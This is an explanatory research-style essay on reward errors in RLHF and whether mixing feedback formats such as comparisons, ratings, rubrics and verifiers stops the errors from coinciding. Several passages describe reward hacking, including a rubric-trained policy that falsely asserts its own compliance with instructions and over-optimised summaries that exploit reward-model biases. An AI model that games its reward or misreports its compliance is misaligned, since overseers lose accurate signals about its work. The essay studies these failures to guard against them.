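# Combining feedback formats so that reward errors do not coincide

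## What are the feedback formats, and how does training exploit their errors?

Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further to produce text that people judge to be good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a sample of the model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Another language model now often does the judging, and for some tasks a simple program can. A judge can pick the better of two outputs, rate one output on a scale, describe its faults in writing, or check it against a list of requirements. Whatever the form of feedback, training ends up maximising a numerical score. That score is sometimes wrong, and training tends to find outputs that score higher than they should. One proposed remedy is to combine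 several forms of feedback, in the hope that an output overrated under one form will not be overrated under another.

### Training on a reward

The *policy* is the model being trained, which gives each possible output $y$ a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ for a prompt $x$. Developers want outputs with a high *true reward* $r^*(x,y)$, which is how good they would judge the output to be with unlimited time and care. Nobody can judge every output in a training run that carefully, so training maximises a *proxy reward* $\hat r(x,y)$ instead. The proxy usually comes from a *reward model*, a language model modified to read a prompt and an output and return a single number.

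Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied this recipe to summaries of Reddit posts, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still describe it as the standard pipeline. The OpenAI team gathered about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and fitted reward models to them. Then came the reinforcement learning. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an update makes summaries that scored better than expected more probable and the others less so. The objective also contains a penalty:

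$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from it. The divergence is zero when the two match, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are somewhat reliable.

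Best-of-$n$ selection applies the same pressure without training. The starting model writes $n$ outputs, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Researchers like the method because they can calculate its KL divergence directly with the formula $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. The divergence is about 1.4 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) for the best of 10 outputs and about 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

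### One summary in five formats

In one of the Reddit posts in that study, a 20-year-old with two jobs forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other job and was left off this week's rota. She asks how to make amends to the boss, who intimidates her. A policy trained on human feedback produced a summary that included all of this except that the boss intimidates her. The summary from a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries contained the false claim that she had been scheduled for the wrong week.

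A **pairwise comparison** of the two would presumably favour the faithful summary. The judge needs no scale, only the two texts side by side. The verdict leaves out how much better the winner is, why it is better, and whether either summary is any good. To turn such verdicts into scores, reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired contests, in which the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores. The training loss is

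$$L_{\mathrm{BT}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the reward model scores the winner of a comparison 1 and the loser 0, the predicted chance of the observed verdict is 73% and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the loss is 1.31. Adding ten points to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, so comparisons can determine only the gaps between scores, not their absolute level. Each comparison label also carries little information. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model fitted to comparisons can credit the wrong feature of the winning output.

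A **rating** scores one output on a fixed scale. Labelers in the summarisation study used 1 to 7 and gave the faithful summary 5 overall, with 7 for accuracy, 6 for coherence and 6 for coverage. The wrong-week summary got 3 overall, and 5, 7 and 3 on the same three axes. (It beat the faithful one on coherence.) A reward model learns from ratings by squared error, where $s$ is the human score:

$$L_{\mathrm{SE}}=\big(\hat r(x,y)-s\big)^2$$

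A rating does measure how good a response is on its own, but each judge has a private idea of what a 5 means, with no second output to anchor it. Whole-number scales are also coarse. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024), annotators both rated and compared the same responses. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, they still showed a consistent preference for one response 45.5% of the time.

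A **written critique** of the second summary might read: "She was left off the schedule, not put on the wrong week, and the boss's temper is missing." No other format shows so directly what to fix. But a further step has to turn the critique into a score or feed it back to the policy as advice, and that step can introduce errors too. The critique also omits any faults the critic did not notice. Kaufmann and colleagues use "critique" differently, for direct feedback on a single behaviour, often just a good-or-bad label. A critique and a comparison can also come from the same judge. One of the judge prompts in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks one language model for both in the same pass. If the model has misread the question, both will probably be less accurate.

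A **rubric** is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A judge, usually a language model, marks each criterion as met ($a_k=1$) or not ($a_k=0$), and the score is the weighted average, here as *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) defines it:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose the rubric for the schedule post gives a summary 3 points for saying she is missing from this week's rota, 2 for the cause, 2 for the question of how to make amends and 1 for the intimidating boss. The faithful summary scores 7/8. The wrong-week summary gives the cause and scores 2/8, though a lenient judge might accept its closing "What do I do?" as a question about amends, which would double the score. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that scoring two outputs also gives a comparison between them, but the scores cannot be recovered from the comparison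 alone. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), policies trained on rubrics did significantly better than policies trained on ratings from a scale. A rubric omits whatever its writer did not think of, so a summary could meet all four criteria above and still be unreadable.

A **verifier** is a check of correctness, such as a unit test for code or an answer matcher for mathematics, and it typically returns 1 or 0. Little about a summary can be checked this way. A program can check the study's limit of fewer than 48 tokens (word fragments), but both summaries pass. Verifiers are inexpensive to run and consistent, but they capture only a narrow part of quality. They can also be wrong about correctness itself. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) notes that mathematics rewards usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misparse an answer, and that unit tests are always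 incomplete. Softer automatic measures can also become less accurate as the policy improves. ROUGE, which counts word overlap with a human-written summary, agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on outputs of the imitation-trained models, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance level, on outputs of the policy trained on human feedback.

### How selection finds the errors

Put the formats on a common scale and each one becomes a signal of the same shape:

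$$\hat r_k(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+e_k(x,y)$$

The term $e_k$ is the *reward error* of format $k$, which is positive when the signal is too high. (Liu and colleagues use the opposite sign.) As an example, four candidate summaries of the schedule post have invented scores from 1 to 7. Signal 1 is a reward model fitted to comparisons that overvalues length, a bias Stiennon and colleagues found in their own reward model. Signal 2 checks whether each statement in the summary appears in the post, so a very short summary has few statements that could fail. Signal 3 is a second reward model fitted to the same comparisons as the first. Errors are in brackets.

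| Candidate | True reward | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 | Mean of 1 and 2 | Mean of 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and complete | 6 | 5 (−1) | 4 (−2) | 5 (−1) | **4.5** | 5 |
| Faithful, omits her question | 5 | 3 (−2) | 5 (0) | 4 (−1) | 4 | 3.5 |
| Long, fluent, wrong week | 3 | **7** (+4) | 1 (−2) | **6** (+3) | 4 | **6.5** |
| Title of the post, copied | 2 | 1 (−1) | **6** (+4) | 1 (−1) | 3.5 | 1 |

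Each signal's errors add up to zero, so no signal is biased on average, but the summary that signal 1 ranks highest has an error of +4. Choosing the highest-scoring output favours outputs that are overrated as well as outputs that are good. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidates are not the best players.

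Averaging signals 1 and 2 selects a good summary, even though each alone picks a bad one, because they overrate different candidates. Averaging signals 1 and 3 doesn't help, because both overrate the wrong-week summary, which then beats the faithful one by a wider margin than under signal 3 alone. Averaging signals 1 and 2 can also fail. Suppose a fifth candidate, long and padded with sentences copied from the post, has a true reward of 2 and an error of +4 on both of these signals. It wins with a mean of 6. Four samples may not include such a text, but training a policy on the average for thousands of steps pushes the policy toward one.

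How much selection costs depends on the shape of the errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case in which the proxy equals a normally distributed true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. An output whose proxy score lies some distance above average then has an expected true reward above average by only a fraction of that distance:

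$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. That is disappointing but safe, since more selection still means more true reward.

Their experiments replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which stood in for the true reward and could be computed at will, and trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons. As optimisation against a proxy continued, the gold reward rose, flattened and then fell. For best-of-$n$, the curve follows $d(a-bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The gold reward peaks at $d=a/2b$, and further optimisation lowers it. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot produce this fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on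 the tail of the error distribution. When very large errors are common enough, optimising the proxy further harms the true goal.

*Reward hacking* is raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors, without a matching rise in true reward. The human judgments in the summarisation study show the same rise and fall, and with the most optimisation, the reward model's scores ran opposite to labelers' preferences. One over-optimised summary turned a man's wish to take up gymnastics into a rant about a "dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby. Summaries of posts about a landlord and a roommate followed nearly the same template, with triple question marks and a closing plea for help.

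Training can also exploit errors in rubric-based rewards. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), reinforcement learning with the most accurate of the pairwise rubric reward models produced a policy that asserted its own compliance with the instructions. This policy did worse than the model it started from on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes such exploitation to the fact that any proxy greatly simplifies what people value, whether humans, AI judges or automatic checkers supply the reward.

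Still, some errors do no harm. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies, that an error on an output the starting policy almost never produces has little effect over a limited period of training. Scoring a mediocre output too low can even help, because it stops the policy from settling on that output. A signal's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to its safety, which depends on whether the signal overrates the outputs that training is moving towards.

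Collecting more judgments of the same kind helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows in an idealised model that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL divergence. The gain therefore stops growing with further optimisation beyond $K\approx\log M$. In the paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and best-of-$n$ up to 8,192, the peak gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%, so a signal with different errors could be worth more than a great many extra labels.

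The first question about combining formats is whether comparisons, ratings, critiques, rubrics and verifiers overrate different outputs, as signals 1 and 2 do in the table, or mostly the same ones. Reward models that use the same format often share errors, and changing the format may or may not prevent this. The second question is whether disagreement between formats can serve as a warning during training. On the wrong-week summary, signals 1 and 2 differ by six points, which should alert someone, while signals 1 and 3 differ by one. But signals 1 and 2 also differ by five points on the copied title, where the fact check is wrong, and they agree exactly on the padded fifth candidate.

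## How much is gained when two signals err independently?

Averaging signal 1 with signal 2 picked a good summary of the schedule post, while averaging it with signal 3 still ranked the wrong-week summary first. The results differ because the correlation between the errors differs for the two pairs, and a short formula calculates the benefit of averaging from that correlation.

### Averaging correlated errors

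Take $k$ signals whose errors all have variance $\sigma^2$ across outputs, and let every pair of errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the sum of the errors is made up of $k$ variances, each $\sigma^2$, and $k(k-1)$ covariances, each $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}e_j\Big)=\frac{k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big[1+(k-1)\rho\big]$$

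With independent errors it would be $\sigma^2/k$. The correlated signals therefore reduce the variance only as much as a smaller number of independent ones would, the *effective number of signals*:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The formula comes from survey sampling, where neighbours tend to give similar answers. Four signals are worth $4/2.2\approx1.8$ independent ones at a correlation of 0.4, and $4/1.3\approx3.1$ at a correlation of 0.1. Adding more signals helps less and less because $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/\rho$, a limit that *RoPoLL* (2026), a paper on panels of language-model judges, calls the saturation law. At a correlation of 0.4 the limit is 2.5, so four signals with a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than a thousand with a correlation of 0.4. This is the main argument for changing the format instead of adding more signals in the same format.

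The resulting gain in true reward depends on the distribution of the errors. In Gao and colleagues' simple case of normally distributed noise, averaging replaces $\mathrm{Var}(e)$ with $\mathrm{Var}(e)/n_{\mathrm{eff}}$. The table applies when a single signal's error varies as much as the true reward does. Its last column is for best-of-$n$ selection from the same number of candidates.

| Signals | Effective number | Share of the apparent gain that is real | Extra true reward gained, against one signal |
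|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 50% | |
| Four, correlation 0.4 | 1.8 | 65% | 14% |
| Four, correlation 0.1 | 3.1 | 75% | 23% |
| Four, independent | 4 | 80% | 26% |

Even complete independence adds only about a quarter, but it matters more when errors are rare and very large. If one of four signals overrates an output by 8 points and the others score it correctly, the average is 2 points too high, compared with 8 if all four share the error.

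The formula also assumes that the signals are equally noisy. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that it describes the average of standardised errors and applies to raw errors only when their variances are equal. Suppose one signal has error variance 1 and an independent second signal has 9. Their plain average has variance $(1+9)/4=2.5$, which is worse than using the better signal alone. Weighting them nine to one in favour of the better signal reduces the variance to 0.9. Adding a new format can therefore increase the error if it is much noisier than the old one and gets the same weight.

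The other assumption is that all pairs have the same correlation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, checks this by also computing $k/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. The two calculations give the same result when all correlations are equal, and they gave nearly the same result for Kohli's panel.

Across the four summaries in the earlier table, the errors of signals 1 and 3 have a correlation of 0.98, so together they are worth 1.01 signals. The errors of signals 1 and 2 have a correlation of −0.44, so that pair is worth 3.5. The effective number can exceed two because signal 2 tends to be too low where signal 1 is too high, so their errors partly cancel.

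### Random error and shared bias

Correlated errors usually have a common source. Each error can be split into a part $b$ that all the signals share and a part $u_j$ that belongs to one signal:

$$e_j(x,y)=b(x,y)+u_j(x,y)$$

If all the labelers like long summaries, $b$ is high for long summaries in every reward model fitted to their judgments. The part $u_j$ comes from chance, such as which labeler saw which summary. The average of $k$ signals has error variance $\mathrm{Var}(b)+\mathrm{Var}(u)/k$, so averaging reduces the random part but not the shared bias. This is equivalent to the earlier formula, since $\rho$ is the share of a single signal's error variance that comes from $b$. At a correlation of 0.4, 40% of a single signal's error variance remains however many signals are averaged.

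A shared bias matters only if it differs between outputs. If every signal scores every summary one point too high, the ranking stays the same and so does the trained policy.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper from Apple, work out what the surviving error does to a policy. They start from a known result: the policy that maximises the proxy reward minus the KL penalty is

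$$\hat\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Since $\hat r=r^*+e$, training on the proxy gives the policy $\pi^*$ that the true reward would have produced, except that each output's probability is multiplied by $\exp(e/\beta)$ and the whole rescaled to sum to one. The loss of true reward, in a form equivalent to theirs, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^*]=-\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}\!\left(r^*,\;\frac{\exp(e/\beta)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\exp(e/\beta)]}\right)$$

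Reward errors do the most harm when they overrate bad outputs. An error of $\epsilon$ multiplies an output's relative probability by $e^{\epsilon/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight, so the effect grows rapidly as the error increases or the penalty weakens. For example, an error of +4 multiplies the relative probability by 2.7 when $\beta=4$, by 55 when $\beta=1$ and by about 3,000 when $\beta=0.5$.

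As an example, suppose the starting policy writes each of the four summaries a quarter of the time, for an average true reward of 4.0. The table gives the true reward of the best policy under each training signal.

| Training signal | $\beta=4$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 4.6 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Signal 1 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Mean of signals 1 and 3 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
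| Mean of signals 1 and 2 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

Under a strong penalty, the three imperfect signals are indistinguishable. As the penalty weakens, signal 1 and its near-copy push the policy below where it started, while the pair with different errors keeps improving it. An experiment that stops training early could easily miss this difference. The paper's abstract describes the gap between the ideal and the actual policy as growing exponentially. In this example, the exponential describes how quickly the policy reaches the point where it writes only the wrong-week summary, and the gap levels off there at 3 points.

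Monteiro Paes and colleagues then analyze ensembles, treating the reward models as independent draws from one distribution, as when a developer repeats the same training run with different random seeds. As the number of models $n$ grows, the true reward of the policy trained on their average converges to that of the policy trained on the distribution's mean reward. The expected gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many models. The ensemble approaches the ideal policy if the mean reward equals the true reward, but if the mean reward is biased, it approaches the biased policy at the same rate.

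The theorem guarantees little about small ensembles because the constant in front of the rate can be as large as $\exp(2R/\beta)/\beta$, where $R$ is the largest score a model can give. With scores up to 7 and $\beta=1$, that is about 1.2 million. The paper contains no ensemble experiments, so its evidence on this point is only mathematical.

A handful of feedback formats doesn't fit the theorem at all. A developer who combines a comparison model, a rating model, a critique scorer and a verifier has four fixed instruments, each with a bias of its own, and can't draw a hundred more formats from the same distribution. Retraining each model many times removes the randomness within its format. What remains is the average of the four biases:

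$$\bar b(x,y)=\tfrac14\big(b_1+b_2+b_3+b_4\big)(x,y)$$

Training produces the right policy only if this average is nearly constant across the outputs that training can reach. This means that where one format overrates an output, the others have to underrate it by the same total amount, and using different formats does not ensure that they will.

Averaging the signals helps even when it only reduces an error. If the comparison model overrates an output by 4 points and the other three signals score it correctly, the average error is 1 point, and at $\beta=1$ the output becomes 2.7 times too likely instead of 55 times. Averaging doesn't shrink the true reward in the same way, because every signal contains it. Subtracting a penalty where the signals disagree would lower that output's score further, but it wouldn't reduce an error that all four share.

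In the Apple paper, Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that the error of a Bradley–Terry model can grow without limit even when the model fits the comparisons perfectly, because comparisons don't record how much better the winner is. They suggest also collecting the strength of each preference, but they have not tried it.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without communicating. All the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority output. Engineers hoped that the teams would make unrelated mistakes, so that two programs that each fail once in a thousand runs would fail together only once in a million.

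Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would imply about 126 such inputs.

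Programs from the two universities also failed on the same inputs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them too. More than one student made a mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. When they do, the angle is 180 degrees if measured at the middle point and zero if measured at an end point, but some versions tested for only one of these values. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. The programs were small and written by students, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not hold for other applications.

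Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen. Let $t(x)$ be the probability that a newly written version fails on input $x$. Two teams working separately both fail on that input with probability $t(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

$$\mathbb{E}[t^2]=\mathbb{E}[t]^2+\mathrm{Var}(t)$$

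The term $\mathbb{E}[t]^2$ is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. A variance is never negative, so two versions produced by one method fail together at least this often, and exactly this often only if every input is equally hard. In practice some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

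The argument also applies to reward models if $x$ is a prompt paired with an output and "failure" means overrating that output. Two reward models trained in the same way on separate data will still overrate some of the same outputs, because some bad outputs are harder to recognise than others.

Deliberately different methods can do better. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each method its own failure function. The probability that a version from method A and a version from method B fail together is

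$$\mathbb{E}[t_A t_B]=\mathbb{E}[t_A]\,\mathbb{E}[t_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(t_A,t_B)$$

A covariance can be negative, unlike a variance. Suppose half of all prompts ask for mathematics and half for stories. Method A overrates bad outputs on 40% of the mathematics prompts and none of the story prompts, while method B overrates them on 40% of the story prompts and none of the mathematics prompts.

| | Mathematics | Stories | All prompts |
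|---|---|---|---|
| Method A fails | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Method B fails | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Two copies of A both fail | 0.16 | 0 | **0.08** |
| A and B would both fail, if independent | | | **0.04** |
| A and B both fail | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Each method fails on a fifth of all prompts, so if their failures were independent, two methods would fail together on $0.2\times0.2=0.04$, or 4%, of prompts. Two copies of A fail together on 8% of prompts, while A and B never fail together. By the earlier formula, the failures of the two copies have a correlation of 0.25, so the pair is worth 1.6 independent signals. The failures of A and B have a correlation of −0.25, so that pair is worth 2.7.

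Real methods are rarely so well matched. The review *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between methods in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in another experiment, though it describes the second case as rather contrived. Any difference between equally reliable methods still helps, because a mixed pair fails together less often on average than two copies of one method, even if the methods' failures are positively correlated.

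If the two methods aren't equally reliable, using the better one twice may work better than combining them. Suppose method B overrated bad outputs on 50% of the mathematics prompts and 90% of the story prompts. B would still be weakest where A is strongest, but A and B would fail together on 10% of all prompts, while two copies of A would fail together on 8%.

These results also count a failure only when both versions fail, and majority voting can behave differently. Littlewood and colleagues note that for two-out-of-three voting, mixing methods is sometimes worse than repeating one. Suppose that three kinds of difficult prompt each make up 10% of the total, and that the other 70% are easy. Method A always fails on kinds 1 and 2, method B on kinds 2 and 3, and method C on kinds 1 and 3. Each method fails on 20% of prompts, but two of the three are wrong on every difficult prompt and outvote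 the third, so the mixed panel fails on 30%. Three copies of A fail on only 20%. The effective-number formula gives 1.7 signals for the mixed panel and 1 for the three copies, but it applies to averaging signals, not to majority voting.

Redundancy improved reliability in the experiment with the 27 programs, even though the programs shared faults. According to Littlewood and colleagues, majority votes among three versions were on average ten times as reliable as single versions, though some trios did worse than some single programs. They conclude that engineers have to measure how much failures coincide and cannot assume it from how the programs were developed. In their review, they apply the same caution to systems that use different inputs and different physical principles, such as two kinds of aircraft instrument. Such systems are probably the closest engineering parallel to different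 feedback formats.

Reward signals have one disadvantage compared with flight software. Training steers the policy toward outputs that the combined signal overrates, whereas a flight program's inputs don't depend on its faults.

### Measuring whether a new format helps

To find out whether two formats behave like methods A and B or like two copies of A, researchers need *trusted labels*, careful judgments that can stand in for the true reward. Kohli's procedure is a good template. Each of his judges gets a list of zeros and ones, with a one for every item on which the judge contradicts the majority of 100 human annotators. If two judges err on fractions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the items, and both err on a fraction $p_{12}$, their error correlation is

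$$\phi=\frac{p_{12}-p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

The effective-number formula uses the average of $\phi$ over all pairs as $\rho$. To see how much of the correlation comes from some items being harder than others, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human annotator disagreement. Very little correlation remained, so shared difficulty, as measured by that disagreement, explains only a small part of it.

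Measuring independence requires correlating the signals' errors rather than their scores. The scores of two good signals correlate anyway because both follow the true reward. If the true reward has the same variance as each signal's error, the scores correlate at 0.5 even when the errors are independent.

For reward hacking, a one in the list should mean that the signal *overrated* the output, and a separate list should record underrating. Otherwise, two signals that are wrong in opposite directions would count as sharing an error, even though their errors cancel when averaged. The sample also has to be large, because if each signal overrates 5% of outputs, independence predicts that both will overrate only two or three in a thousand.

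The correlation between two signals' errors can depend heavily on which outputs are used to measure it. The errors of signals 1 and 2 have a correlation of −0.44 over the four summaries of the schedule post. Adding the padded fifth candidate, which both signals overrate by 4 points, raises it to +0.08. A trained policy would write mostly texts like the fifth candidate, so a correlation measured on the starting model's outputs can be far off by the end of training. The measurement should use outputs from the trained policy, preferably from several points during training.

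Feedback formats are hard to compare fairly. If one team's comparison model and another team's rating model make different mistakes, the cause could be the format, the annotators, the prompts or the base model. The information given to the judge also matters. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cites a result from VerifyBench, a benchmark for answer checkers, that withholding the reference answer lowers a judge's accuracy by 5 to 18 percentage points. A verifier that sees the reference answer and a comparison judge that doesn't will therefore differ for reasons unrelated to format.

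The solution is to vary only the format. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the same language models judged the same items both one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric at once. On a set of graded chemistry answers, the judge DeepSeek was 2.2 points more accurate with the whole rubric, a difference within the margin of error. Of the 119 units in that data set, scoring by criterion was more accurate on 24 and scoring by whole rubric on 38, so the two formats made different errors on at least half of the units. This looks encouraging for mixing formats, though some of the difference may be chance, since a judge that scores the same items twice in the same format can also score them differently. A fair test needs repeated scoring in the same format as a baseline.

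The psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed a design for this in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), which is to measure several traits by several methods and put all the correlations in one table. They regarded every test score as reflecting both the trait and the method. In one of their examples, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy had a correlation of only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings evidently depended more on how classmates rate each other than on courtesy.

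If ratings of courtesy and honesty correlate, the two traits may really go together in the children, or the raters may give good marks to children they like. A single correlation can't show which. Campbell and Fiske therefore compare two correlations between the same pair of traits, one within a method and one across methods. In their made-up example, traits A and B correlate at 0.51 when one method measures both and at 0.22 when different methods do. The difference suggests how much the shared method adds to the correlation.

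For summaries, the traits could be accuracy, coverage and coherence, and the methods could be the feedback formats. The same annotators would judge the same summaries in each format, and some would repeat a format after a delay. The reward models for each format would start from the same base model and get the same amount of annotation time. Researchers would then subtract the trusted labels and correlate the remaining errors. Campbell and Fiske could not do this because there is no trusted label for a trait like courtesy. If errors correlate at 0.6 when an annotator repeats a format and at 0.3 when the same annotator changes format, changing format has helped. If both correlations are 0.6, the errors come from the annotator or the summaries, and a new format won't remove them.

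Existing studies of language-model judges cover parts of this design. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), every judge scores every essay several times, which separates a judge's consistency from its agreement with human scores. The distinction matters because consistency is easy to mistake for accuracy. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows that clustered errors can raise Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of internal consistency, so a judge that makes the same mistake on every line of a rubric looks very reliable by that measure.

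### Estimating errors without trusted labels

Trusted labels are expensive, but a method from 1979 seems to make them unnecessary. Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* estimates how often clinicians make mistakes in patient records when the right answer is unknown. The method infers each observer's error rate from the pattern of agreement between observers, and researchers now apply it to panels of language models.

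A simplified version shows how it works. Three judges give yes-or-no verdicts, and judge $i$ is wrong with probability $\epsilon_i$ whichever answer is correct. If their errors are independent, judges 1 and 2 agree with probability $a_{12}=(1-\epsilon_1)(1-\epsilon_2)+\epsilon_1\epsilon_2$, which rearranges to $2a_{12}-1=(1-2\epsilon_1)(1-2\epsilon_2)$. The other two pairs give similar equations, and together the three equations yield

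$$(1-2\epsilon_1)^2=\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

Every quantity on the right-hand side can be counted without knowing any correct answers. If three independent judges are each wrong 20% of the time, each pair agrees 68% of the time, and the formula correctly gives $\epsilon_1=0.2$, assuming the judges do better than chance.

If the three judges are wrong on the same 20% of items, they always agree, and the formula gives an error rate of zero. The mixed panel of methods A, B and C from the voting example is an intermediate case. Each pair agrees on 80% of prompts, and the formula gives an error rate of 11%, a little over half the true figure. Inferring accuracy from agreement is justified only if the judges have no other reason to agree. The full Dawid–Skene model allows error rates to vary with the correct answer, but it also assumes, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026)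 states, that the judges' verdicts are independent once the correct label is fixed. Using such a model to test whether formats err independently would therefore be circular.

More elaborate statistics can't get around this. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) examine what can be inferred about the share of truly positive items from the verdicts of a panel of language models whose errors may depend on each other in any way. Without further assumptions, any share from 0% to 100% fits the data, because the verdicts might follow the same pattern on positive and negative items. Assuming that positive items tend to get at least as many positive verdicts as negative items do doesn't narrow the range. Chen et al. see little reason to expect independent errors from language models, which share training data, benchmarks and alignment methods, and are sometimes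 trained on each other's outputs.

A modest number of trusted labels can bound the share of good outputs, however the judges' errors depend on each other. If these labels show that a panel accepts at least 90% of good outputs and rejects at least 90% of bad ones, and the panel accepts 70% of a new batch, then the bounds that Chen and colleagues derive put the share of good outputs in that batch between 67% and 78%. During training, though, the two 90% figures hold only while the policy keeps writing the kind of output that was checked. If it learns to write bad outputs that the panel accepts, the acceptance rate will rise while quality falls, and only fresh labels on recent outputs will reveal the drop.

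## Do ensembles of similar reward models err independently?

The easiest way to get several reward models is to train the same one several times with different random seeds. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that averaging five such models made reward hacking rarer, but policies still exploited errors the models shared. This result is the reason to ask whether signals in different formats would share fewer errors.

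### Changing only the random seed

The team, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Each copy had its own random starting weights and its own sample of the same web text. They then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size. Two tasks used pairwise comparisons: TL;DR (Reddit summaries from the OpenAI study) and Helpfulness (replies from a digital assistant). In the third, XSum/NLI, the policy had to summarise news articles without making claims the articles don't support.

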